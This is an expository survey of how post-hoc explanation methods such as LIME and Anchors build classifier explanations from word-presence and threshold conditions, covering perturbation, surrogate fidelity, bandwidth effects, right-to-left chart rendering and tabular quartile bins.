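# Word-Presence and Threshold Conditions as Building Blocks of Classifier Explanations

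## What an explanation is built from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a film review, it might return "positive" or "negative"; given a loan application, "grant" or "deny". Most classifiers are now built by machine learning, which fits a model to past examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain a classifier's decisions after the fact. Many of these methods treat the classifier as a black box, using only the inputs they submit and the outputs they get back. They build their explanations from small yes-or-no conditions, such as "the word 'refund' appears" or "income is above 40,000". The choice of conditions limits what an explanation can express and affects how easily a person can use it.

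### Features and atoms

The numbers a classifier uses rarely suit a human reader. A text classifier, for example, may represent each word by an embedding, a long list of numbers that training arranges so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Knowing that the 83rd number was high doesn't help a reader understand the classification. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore separates the classifier's features from a second description of the input meant for people, a row of 0s and 1s that records which words are present. Table columns such as age and income already mean something to people, but an income of 31,000 doesn't explain why a loan was refused until it is compared with something, such as a threshold.

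An explanation is built from atoms. An atom is a function p from the set X of possible inputs to {0, 1}, where p(z) = 1 if the input z satisfies a given condition and p(z) = 0 if it does not. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) calls the same object a "predicate"; other papers use "literal" or "interpretable component". The set of atoms that a method may use is its vocabulary. A vocabulary of d atoms maps each input to a vector of d zeros and ones.

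*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the sentence "This movie is not bad" as a running example. Its vocabulary has five word-presence atoms, one for each word, and its vector is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Deleting "not" changes the vector to (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), which stands for "This movie is bad". The atoms come from the original sentence's own words, so the original's vector is always all ones, and a word it lacks has no atom.

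For tabular data, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a loan applicant who is 22, has no job or car, and is asking for 10,000. Four atoms describe this applicant. The same atoms give a different vector for a second, invented applicant who is 41, also has no job or car, and wants 3,000.

| Atom | Applicant aged 22 | Applicant aged 41 |
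|---|---|---|
| age is at most 25 | 1 | 0 |
| has no job | 1 | 1 |
| amount is above 5,000 | 1 | 0 |
| has no car | 1 | 1 |

Methods for tables differ largely in how they choose thresholds such as 25 and 5,000. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) analyses a common two-step method in detail. Discretisation cuts each numeric attribute into ranges, called bins. Binarisation then records whether a value falls in the same bin as the value of the explained instance, the input whose classification needs explaining. Without bins, the atom would have to be "exactly the same value". Sokol and Flach show why that fails with the example of a product that contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g. Products with 0 g and with 100 g would both count as "different", though a person thinks in terms of "high sugar content".

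### Vocabulary, form and switching off

The designers of an explanation method make at least three decisions. They choose a vocabulary of atoms and an explanation form, which is the way the atoms combine. They also decide what happens to the input when an atom goes from 1 to 0.

Liu and colleagues formally define the main forms of explanation for a classifier f and an explained instance x. An attribution is a list of pairs (p, w), where the weight w expresses how strongly the atom p counts for or against the prediction. A sufficient condition is an if-then rule, given by a set Q of atoms such that f(z) = f(x) whenever z satisfies all of Q. A counterfactual adds a set C of atoms that must be false and leads to a different class y ≠ f(x), so that f(z) = y whenever z satisfies all of Q and none of C. A decision tree, which tests one atom after another, contains rules of both kinds along its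 branches.

Any of these forms can use the five atoms of the film sentence. An attribution might give "not" a large positive weight. A rule might be "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the prediction is positive". The counterfactual would be "if 'bad' is present and 'not' is absent, the prediction is negative". LIME (the method of *Why Should I Trust You?*) and Anchors use the same word-presence atoms, and the main difference is that LIME produces weights while Anchors produces rules.

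Explanations with the same vocabulary and form can still differ in how they switch an atom off. To test a rule about words, a program makes perturbations, which are copies of the input with some atoms switched off. In the published description of Anchors, a switched-off word is replaced by a random word of the same part of speech, with similar words more likely. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) point out in *A Sea of Words* that the official software instead inserts a fixed placeholder for an unknown word by default. The classifier labels quite different sentences under the two procedures, but a reader who sees the rule "not, bad" cannot tell which one produced it.

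Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, offer good evidence that such decisions can be made separately. They describe 26 existing methods by how each removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises the effect, then build more than 60 new methods by mixing the options. Their scheme takes the features as given. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, make the human-readable representation a separate module, alongside data sampling and explanation generation. They also warn that a choice in one module can restrict the others. A linear model, for example, yields only weights, so getting logical conditions requires something like a tree.

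### Deleting a word, replacing an income

To find out what the classifier returns for a vector such as (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), a program must first turn the vector back into an input. This is simple for text. The program stores the original word order, drops every word whose entry is 0 and submits the rest, so the same vector always gives the same text. Sokol and Flach attribute this simplicity to text classifiers accepting inputs of varying length, whereas a classifier for tables usually requires a value in every column.

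Suppose an applicant earns 31,000 and the atom is "income lies between 20,000 and 40,000". Switching the atom off means that the income is outside this range, not that it is missing. The income could then be 5,000 or 400,000, and the classifier may well refuse one and accept the other. Leaving the atom on doesn't determine the income either, because the column needs a single number rather than a range. Once the bins are set, a row always encodes to the same 0s and 1s, but turning these back into a row requires a random draw. LIME, for instance, draws from a bell curve fitted to the values in each bin and clipped at the bin's edges. Two runs on the same applicant can therefore produce different rows and different explanations. Sokol and colleagues identify this step as a source of the instability that earlier users of LIME had reported without finding its cause.

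Sokol and colleagues suggest avoiding decoding by drawing complete rows first and encoding them afterwards. The rows are still drawn at random, but they must be close to the applicant, and the classifier must not give them all the same output. This does not work for text, because random sequences of characters would be meaningless.

The distribution from which a replacement value is drawn also matters. If a program picks a new income at random from the whole data set without changing the other features, it can create an unemployed 19-year-old with a surgeon's salary. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistently with the standard axioms of probability is to draw its value from its conditional distribution given the remaining features. That distribution is seldom known, but they prove that several simpler procedures approximate it. Removing words from text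 can also produce unnatural inputs. The classifier's training data may not have included sentences with missing words, and Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that the meaningless sentences that placeholders create can fool a classifier.

### Surrogates and fidelity

Once the program has a collection of perturbations and the classifier's output for each, it can fit a surrogate: a simple model g that takes the vector z′ of an input z and tries to reproduce f(z). The surrogate might be a weighted sum or a small decision tree, and the explanation is read off from it. How well it imitates the classifier is its fidelity. For classification, *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) uses the plainest definition, the share of inputs on which the two agree:

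fidelity(g) = (number of inputs z in Z with g(z′) = f(z)) / (number of inputs in Z)

The collection Z determines whether an explanation is local or global. A local explanation concerns one decision, and its Z contains inputs near the explained instance. A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over the whole data set. Ribeiro and colleagues note in the LIME paper that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that decides one case may hardly matter in others.

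Guidotti and colleagues measured the difference on three data sets. They fitted a small tree to generated neighbours of each person and compared these local trees with a single tree fitted to all the test cases. The local trees reached a fidelity of 0.988 on German credit records, against 0.571 for the single tree; on records of criminal defendants the figures were 0.992 and 0.935. (These are F1 scores, which are related to the share of cases where the tree and the classifier agree.) The comparison favours the local trees, because each tree was scored on the inputs used to fit it and a neighbourhood is easier to fit than a whole population. The gap on the German data was much smaller for predictions about the explained person, where the local trees agreed with the classifier 92.5% of the time and the single tree 88.0%. The global explanation was also larger on the defendants' data, where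 the single tree was 12 levels deep and the local trees averaged fewer than five.

### Precision and coverage

A rule needs different measures, because it applies only to some inputs. Let A be a rule, with A(z) = 1 when z satisfies all its atoms, and let D be the distribution from which the inputs z come. In the Anchors paper Ribeiro and colleagues give definitions that amount to these:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that A(z) = 1)

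coverage(A) = P(A(z) = 1)

Suppose 80 of 1,000 loan applicants are at most 25 years old and have no job. If the classifier denies 76 of those 80, the rule "at most 25 and no job, therefore deny" has a precision of 76/80 = 0.95 and a coverage of 80/1,000 = 0.08. Adding the atom "amount is above 5,000" might raise the precision to 1, but it cannot raise the coverage.

Both measures depend on D, and authors do not all use the same one. Lopardo and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that a classifier rates as positive, explained by the rule "great, not, bad, fine". The rule has a precision of 0.97, measured on perturbed copies of that review. Its coverage is 0.12, measured on real reviews, because 12% of those in the collection contain all four words. If they had measured coverage on perturbed copies in which each word survives with probability one half, any rule of four words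 that each occur once in the review would have a coverage of 1/16, or about 0.06, however common the words are in real reviews.

### Counting the rules

Expressiveness is the number of different regions of the input space that a vocabulary can describe, and for tables one can count them. Suppose a table has ten numeric attributes, each cut into four bins, and an instance lies in the second bin of every attribute. If the vocabulary has one atom per attribute, "same bin as the instance", a rule either includes that atom or leaves the attribute unconstrained. This gives two options per attribute and 2^10 = 1,024 rules.

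A rule can instead allow any run of adjacent bins that contains the instance. The run can start at bin 1 or 2 and end at bin 2, 3 or 4, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 options per attribute, including the full range, which imposes no constraint. Ten attributes therefore give 6^10 = 60,466,176 rules. These rules need only three threshold atoms per attribute. If the income bins meet at 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000, an applicant who earns 31,000 satisfies "above 20,000", "at most 40,000" and "at most 60,000". These atoms have eight subsets but define only six distinct ranges, because "at most 60,000" is redundant when "at most 40,000" is present. Thirty threshold atoms thus describe about 59,000 times as many regions as ten same-bin atoms.

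The extra regions are useful when the classifier's boundaries do not follow single bins. Suppose a classifier accepts everyone who earns more than 20,000, and each of four income bins holds a quarter of the applicants. The best rule from the small vocabulary is "between 20,000 and 40,000, therefore grant", which is perfectly precise and covers 25% of applicants. "Above 20,000" is just as precise and covers 75%. The small vocabulary does worse when the explanation uses weights, because the 0 for income groups the refused applicants in the bottom bin with the accepted ones in the top two. Sokol and Flach describe this as information lost in binarisation, even when the bins follow the classifier closely. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in a given vocabulary at all. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro" cannot be explained by which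 patches of the image are present.

A larger vocabulary can thus fit the classifier better, and it never fits worse if it keeps all the old atoms and the search is exhaustive. But exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. At 1,000 classifier calls per rule, checking the 1,024 rules takes about a million calls, and checking the 60 million takes about 60 billion. Because the number of candidates grows exponentially, Anchors uses an approximate search. With so many candidates, a few will also look precise by sampling luck alone.

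The effort required of the reader is harder to measure. "Income between 20,000 and 60,000" is no harder to read than "income between 20,000 and 40,000", so in this example nearly all the effort is in the search. Reading becomes harder when an explanation needs many atoms or many rules. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) describes how rule-based surrogates cover more of the input space by adding rules for ever narrower slices, until the whole becomes difficult to follow. LIME penalizes this complexity in its objective, selecting the surrogate with the smallest sum L + Ω, where L measures infidelity near the instance and Ω measures complexity, for example the number of non-zero weights or the depth of a tree. Such an Ω counts atoms regardless of their content. Five conditions like "the word 'refund' appears" would get the same penalty as five like "the review praises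 the acting", although anyone can check for a word at a glance and two people may disagree about the praise.

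## Presence of a word: LIME on text

Ribeiro and colleagues chose word presence as LIME's basic unit for text largely because people find it easy to understand. They argued that an explanation has to take its reader's limits into account. Nobody can follow weights on thousands of features, even when every weight can be inspected, and a layperson may do best with a short list of weighted items. The items should also be things the reader already knows about, because readers use that knowledge to decide whether to trust a prediction. A list of words has the same form for any classifier, so a reader can compare two quite different classifiers side by side.

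The main example in the LIME paper is a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject, so even a reader with no training in machine learning can see that something has gone wrong. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

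LIME adds up one weight per word. Ribeiro and colleagues also admitted that if the effect of one word depends heavily on another, even in texts close to the one being explained, there may be no faithful list of weights.

### The default algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what LIME's code did by default as of October 2020. Take the review "Service was slow and the soup was cold". It has eight words but only seven distinct ones, so d = 7 and there are seven atoms. The program makes each perturbation as follows:

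1. It draws a number s from 1 to d, each equally likely. Suppose s = 2.
2. It picks s distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of each. If it picks "was" and "cold", the text becomes "Service slow and the soup", which is three words shorter.
3. It sends the shortened text to the classifier and records the probability of the class under explanation.
4. It gives the sample a weight π that is larger the closer the sample is to the original.

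The weight comes from the cosine distance D between the sample's vector of 0s and 1s and the original's vector of all ones:

D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

π = exp(−D² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls with distance. The code multiplies distances by 100, so its default bandwidth of 25 corresponds to ν = 0.25. At that setting, the sample above has a weight of 0.83. The weight is 0.98 for a text missing a tenth of its distinct words, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths. The distance depends only on how many distinct words are deleted, so deleting "and" and "the" moves a text exactly as far from the original as deleting "slow" and "cold".

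After 5,000 samples the program fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It looks for the β that minimises

Σᵢ πᵢ (f(xᵢ) − β₀ − β₁zᵢ₁ − … − β_d zᵢ_d)² + λ‖β‖²

where f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for sample i and zᵢⱼ is 1 if word j survived in it. The default λ is 1, which hardly matters with thousands of samples and a few dozen words. The numbers β₁ to β_d are the explanation, though the user normally sees only the largest.

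Other implementations differ from the original. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the original code, keeps the 5,000 samples and the bandwidth of 25 and shows ten words. It splits text at every character that cannot be part of a word, including the apostrophe, so "don't" becomes two atoms, "don" and "t". Interpreto makes 100 perturbations by default, with a perturbation probability of 0.5. If that probability applies to each word separately, a 30-word text will usually lose between 10 and 20 words, whereas LIME's uniform draw also produces many texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty. ELI5 uses the cosine similarity itself as the sample's weight unless the user sets a bandwidth. Two people may therefore report different "LIME weights" for the same review and the same classifier.

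### What the weights mean for simple classifiers

LIME's output is easiest to judge when the classifier's workings are already known. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for those values. The number of samples their proof requires grows with d⁹ and with exp(10/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹, so the theorem gives no guarantee for 5,000 samples. Support for using the formula in practice comes from their experiments, in which they ran LIME 100 times on each of several restaurant reviews with 29 to 52 distinct words. The weights clustered around the predicted values at the default settings but varied greatly with only 50 samples.

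The simplest classifier outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. For this classifier, LIME returns a weight of exactly 1 for that word and 0 for every other word.

LIME's explanations are nearly as good for linear models. Mardaoui and Garreau considered models that multiply each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and add up the results. TF-IDF is high for a word that is frequent in the text and rare in the collection, and their version scales each text's values so that the squares sum to 1. For long texts and a large bandwidth, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 × its coefficient × its TF-IDF value in the original text. The factor exceeds 1 because, when LIME deletes words, the scaling raises the values of those that remain. The factor is roughly the same for every word, so it preserves their ranking. The approximation was worse at ν = 0.05, where it overestimated the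 weights.

Trouble starts with classifiers that require several words at once. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only if p given words are all present. The chance that all p survive the random deletions is (d − p)/((p + 1)d), which is close to 1/(p + 1) in a long text. With a large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's general formula then reduces to

weight of each required word = 6 × (1/(p + 1) − 1/(p + 2)) = 6/((p + 1)(p + 2))

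The weights of all other words tend to 0. For ordinary reviews, the limit is already close to the exact value. With 30 distinct words and p = 2, the exact value is 0.499 and the limit is 0.5. The intercept β₀ tends to 4/(p + 1) − 6/(p + 2), so one can also calculate the surrogate's output.

| Required words (p) | Weight of each | Intercept | Surrogate's output, all present | Surrogate's output, one missing |
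|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In every row the classifier returns 1 when all the words are present and 0 when one is missing. LIME finds the right words each time, but a reader who sees four words with a weight of 0.2 each would reasonably think that removing one would change the classifier's output only slightly. With six required words the surrogate returns 0.46 for the original text, which is below one half even though the classifier returns 1.

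The number of times a required word occurs doesn't affect its LIME weight. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested a classifier that needs both "very" and "good" on a review with four copies of "very", then with five. In theory, LIME gives the two words equal weights in both versions, because it removes every copy of a word at once. Anchors builds its rules from the same word-presence conditions, but adding the fifth copy made a word disappear from its rule.

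LIME's formula is also linear in the classifier: the explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. One can therefore handle more complicated rules by splitting them up. Mardaoui and Garreau used a small tree that outputs 1 if "food" is present, or if "about" and "everything" both are. Writing 1 or 0 for each word's presence, this equals

food + about × everything − food × about × everything

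In the limit, "food" gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" get 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. These weights fairly summarize which word matters most, but they don't show that "about" is useless without "everything".

### "Good" without "not"

A classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "good" and does not contain "not" can be written as good − good × not. For a review that contains both words, the single-word term contributes 1 to the coefficient of "good", and the product contributes −0.5 to the coefficient of each word. LIME's coefficients therefore tend to +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", with an intercept of 1/6.

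| "good" | "not" | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | 1 | 0.67 |
| present | present | 0 | 0.17 |
| absent | absent | 0 | 0.17 |
| absent | present | 0 | −0.33 |

In the classifier, "not" lowers the output by 1 when "good" is present and has no effect otherwise. In the surrogate, it lowers the output by 0.5 in both cases, so the interaction is lost. Suppose another classifier starts every review at 0.5, adds 0.5 for "good" and subtracts 0.5 for "not", whether or not the other word is present. Its surrogate would have the same two weights and differ only in the intercept. The weights therefore cannot show whether a classifier understands negation.

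If the review is "good soup", "not" has no atom and never appears in a perturbation, so LIME cannot distinguish this classifier from one that depends only on "good". Explaining the effect of a missing word requires atoms for absence, and explaining a classifier that treats a word differently at the start and end of a text requires atoms for position.

### How the bandwidth can flip a sign

The weights of +0.5 and −0.5 assume a large bandwidth. For a long text at the default bandwidth of 0.25, the same calculation gives about +0.37 for "good" and −0.63 for "not". As the bandwidth shrinks further, the weights approach 0 and −1, which reflect the effect of deleting each word on its own from a review that contains both. Deleting "good" leaves the output at 0, and deleting "not" raises it to 1. A small bandwidth therefore approximates the effect of deleting a single word, while a large one averages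 over texts in which many other words are also missing.

The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose a classifier of restaurant reviews returns 0.5 for reviews without "funny", 1.0 for reviews with "funny" but not "smell", and 0.25 for reviews with both. In a review with both words, deleting "funny" raises the output from 0.25 to 0.5, so a small bandwidth gives "funny" a weight near −0.25. A large bandwidth includes many texts without "smell", where "funny" raises the output, and the weight becomes +0.125. At the default bandwidth, the weight is close to zero.

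Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal in a real review, where the weight of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. A smaller bandwidth makes the explanation more local, but fewer samples then meaningfully affect the fit, so the results vary more from run to run. It is worth at least rerunning LIME at a few bandwidths before relying on a word's sign.

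### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human subjects. They trained two kinds of interpretable classifier on book and DVD reviews, limiting each to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words mattered. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is encouraging, but both kinds of classifier used word presence or counts as features, so LIME could always express the right answer in terms of words.

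They then used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to recruit people who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. The participants chose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier. One used the original posts, and the other used posts from which the researchers had removed many features that would not carry over to other texts, such as headers. To test how well both versions worked on other texts, the researchers collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

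| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers had the higher accuracy on the usual test. Each participant saw six documents, with explanations of up to six words from each classifier side by side, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. There were four groups of 100 participants. The explanations came from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were either random or chosen so that their explanations covered many important words without repetition. Participants in all four groups were good at identifying the better classifier, and the group with LIME and chosen documents did best. No group saw the documents without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show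 how much the explanations added to what people could guess from the texts alone.

In the second experiment, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten documents with ten-word explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person had marked. Five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more on each of the next 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages, which the participants never saw, rose clearly. Each chain of three people removed about 200 words with chosen documents and 157 with random ones. At least half of the participants had marked 174 of the 200 words, and all of them had marked 68.

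Word atoms were useful here because the classifier's fault was its reliance on individual irrelevant words, which people could recognise and delete. If the classifier had instead failed to handle "not good", participants would have seen two ordinary words and no reason to remove either. The classifier was also a simple one based on word counts, which matters for the main objection to the method.

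### Are deleted-word texts a fair test?

Deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", an example from *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024). In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object that LIME fits its weights to a classifier's unreliable outputs for such fragments. The strength of this objection depends on the classifier. One that only counts words ignores grammar, though it may still respond oddly to very short texts. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current text classifiers, interpret each word in the context of the others, so broken grammar is more likely to distort their outputs.

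Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, take seriously the reply that there is nothing false about LIME's weights. On this reasoning, the classifier did produce the outputs LIME used, and those outputs changed because words were removed. Training on fragments might have led to different outputs, but it would also have made a different classifier.

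Hase and colleagues object that people expect the weights to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, which they may not. They imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. An explanation method replaces a word with a special mask symbol and measures the change in the model's output. The model has never seen that symbol, so its output there depends largely on the random numbers from which training started and on technical settings. Part of the word's measured importance is therefore accidental. The objection is strongest for a symbol that never occurs in training. It is weaker when the method simply deletes a word, because the result, such as "This movie great", at least resembles things that people write.

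Their remedy is to train on such texts by adding to each training batch a copy of every input with 50% to 95% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) removed. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six data sets, and the classifiers became much more robust to missing words. This helps someone who is building a classifier but not someone who has to explain one already in use, because, by the argument above, the retrained classifier is a different one.

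Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. They scored each set by how confident the classifier remained when given only those words, and by how far its confidence fell without them. Given the same computing budget, LIME did not consistently beat random search. The comparison favours random search, which can optimise the score directly while LIME has a different objective, but the result is still poor for a method meant to find the words that matter.

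Mihaila and colleagues try to avoid fragments altogether by keeping the words marked 1 unchanged and having a large language model fill the gaps. In half the samples the language model must preserve the predicted class, and in the other half it must push the text towards another class. They tested the method on 150 texts, measuring how well its weights matched the words that human annotators had judged decisive. The score is the chance that a word judged decisive ranks above one that was not, so guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.681 on film reviews and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences, which they report as 34% and 135% better than LIME.

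The size of these gains is open to doubt. The percentages imply that LIME scored about 0.51 on the reviews and 0.25 on the ungrammatical sentences, and 0.25 is far enough below chance to suggest a problem with the set-up. The paper gives LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, but the text code uses 25. If Mihaila and colleagues passed 0.75 to that code, a ten-word sentence with one word missing would have had a weight of less than one ten-billionth, leaving LIME almost nothing to fit. Agreement with annotators is also a doubtful measure of fidelity, because if a classifier relies on "Posting", a faithful explanation should list "Posting" even if a person would not have marked it.

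Filling the gaps with a language model also changes what the atom means. If the model replaces "terrible" with "great", the change in the classifier's output combines the effect of removing "terrible" with the effect of adding "great". LIME's deletions are cruder, but a 0 always means that the word is absent.

LIME has also been criticized for the computation it requires. Using 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) point out in *PLEX* that thousands of samples require heavy computation when the classifier is a large language model. They train a small network to predict importance scores from the classifier's internal representation of the text. They report more than 92% agreement with LIME and with SHAP, a related method that divides the output among the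 words by a rule from game theory. Their method requires access to the classifier's internals, and a network that reproduces LIME's weights will also reproduce their faults. Mihaila and colleagues cut the number of samples to 20, so many reviews have fewer samples than weights to estimate.

### When the reader cannot read the word

A word-presence atom is readable only if the word is displayed correctly. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, examined LIME and SHAP charts for Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, which are written from right to left. The weights were correct, but the charts often showed letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, the charts also failed to join letters that should connect. Matplotlib, the general plotting library that draws the labels, causes these errors, so changing how LIME computes its weights would not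 fix them.

To measure the damage, Zia and Malik rendered 200 words per language as chart labels and had a text-recognition program read them back. The character error rate is the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the word. A rate of 0 means perfect recovery, and a rate near 1 means almost none of the word was recovered. They tested the library's default rendering, the common workaround of rearranging the letters beforehand, and their own package, SHAP-RTL. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, handles text differently from earlier versions, so they ran the tests on both it and an earlier version.

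| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The new version largely fixes the default labels but breaks the workaround, because the library now reverses text that the programmer has already reversed. The library gives no error message, so a team that had fixed its charts may not notice that an update has broken them. The remaining errors for Hebrew and Urdu come mostly from the recognition program, which also made errors on correctly drawn words in those languages. Urdu readers are also used to a sloping style of script called Nastaliq, which Matplotlib uses only if the programmer supplies a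 suitable font.

The study also gives a reason to use whole words as atoms. Many language models split words into fragments, and a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no correct form of its own, so no font can display it properly. Zia and Malik did not test their charts on native readers. SHAP-RTL's charts still run from left to right, and their labels are inserted as images, which screen readers cannot read aloud.

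## Quartile ranges: LIME on tables

When LIME explains a text classifier, each distinct word in the input is an atom. A numeric column has no such natural units, so LIME makes atoms by dividing the column's values into ranges, which by default each hold a quarter of the data. If the poorest quarter of applicants earn up to 20,000 and the next quarter up to 40,000, an applicant who earns 31,000 gets the atom "income is above 20,000 and at most 40,000". This is an interval atom, a condition that places a number between two values.

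Most of LIME's odd behaviour on tables arises because, when this atom is off, LIME records the same 0 for the one poorer quarter and the two richer ones.

### The default algorithm

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numeric columns and analyse it mathematically. The user supplies a data set, which need not be the one that trained the classifier. LIME finds the three quartiles of each column and cuts there, which gives four bins, and it stores the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin. Suppose the cuts for income are 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. LIME then builds each perturbed row one column at a time:

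1. It picks one of the four bins, each with probability 1/4. Suppose it picks the top one.
2. It draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with that bin's mean and standard deviation that stops at the bin's edges. Suppose it draws 73,500.
3. It records 1 if the bin is the applicant's own and 0 if not. Here it records 0.

When every column has a value, LIME sends the whole row to the classifier and stores the probability of the class under explanation. It gives the row a weight that depends on m, the number of columns with a 0:

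π = exp(−m / (2ν²))

After generating 5,000 rows, LIME uses ridge regression to fit a linear surrogate to the 0s and 1s, as it does for text. The default penalty of λ = 1 again hardly matters. In an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg, the weights shrank visibly only when λ was comparable to the number of rows.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as ν = √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns. With that value, a row that matches the applicant in no column still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a row that matches in every column. A typical row, which differs in three quarters of its columns, has a weight of 0.61. Close matches are also very rare. Ten columns have 4¹⁰ combinations of bins, about a million, so 5,000 draws will seldom include a row that shares all ten of the applicant's bins. The distance also ignores magnitude, so for an applicant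 with an income of 31,000, incomes of 40,100 and 400,000 each count as one mismatch. As Sokol and colleagues point out, the explanation is local mostly because of the choice of atoms, since LIME keeps only the bins that contain the applicant and discards the others.

### What a weight compares

The simplest case is a table with one attribute x, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that the cuts fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Without the ridge penalty, a least-squares fit to a single 0/1 input has an easy solution:

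weight = average output inside the bin − average output in the other three bins

For the instance x = 0.6, the atom is "x is between 0.5 and 0.75". If the model returns its input, f(x) = x, its average output is 0.625 inside the bin and (0.125 + 0.375 + 0.875)/3 = 0.458 outside it, so the weight is +0.17. The table gives the weights for all four bins, both for this model and for a classifier that outputs 1 when x is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

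| Bin of the instance | Weight for f(x) = x | Weight for a step at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.93 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| 0.75 to 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 |

The weights in the first column change sign although f rises at the same rate everywhere. A weight of −0.17 for "x is between 0.25 and 0.5" means that instances in this range get lower outputs, on average, than instances in the other three ranges taken together. It doesn't mean that raising x lowers the output.

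LIME does worse on the step classifier. The points 0.27 and 0.45 are on opposite sides of the step and receive predictions of 0 and 1. Because they lie in the same bin, LIME gives both the same explanation, a weight of +0.13. (This figure assumes that values are spread evenly within the bin. LIME's truncated Gaussian puts more of them near the middle, where the output is 1, which raises the weight to about +0.22 for both points.) The points 0.24 and 0.27 receive the same prediction, but the first has a weight of −0.93 and the second a positive one. A reader would therefore place the classifier's boundary at 0.25 instead of 0.3, where the prediction changes.

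### Linear models and unused columns

Garreau and von Luxburg extend this calculation to any number of columns and any classifier with bounded outputs. They prove that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of rows grows. If the bandwidth is large, the value for column j is

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (E[f(x) given that xⱼ is in the instance's bin] − E[f(x)])

where p is the number of bins and E denotes an average over LIME's perturbed rows. The factor p/(p − 1) converts a comparison with all rows into a comparison with the rows outside the bin, so this is the same difference as before. Their formula for smaller bandwidths also rearranges to a difference between an average inside the bin and one outside, except that rows matching the instance on other columns count for more.

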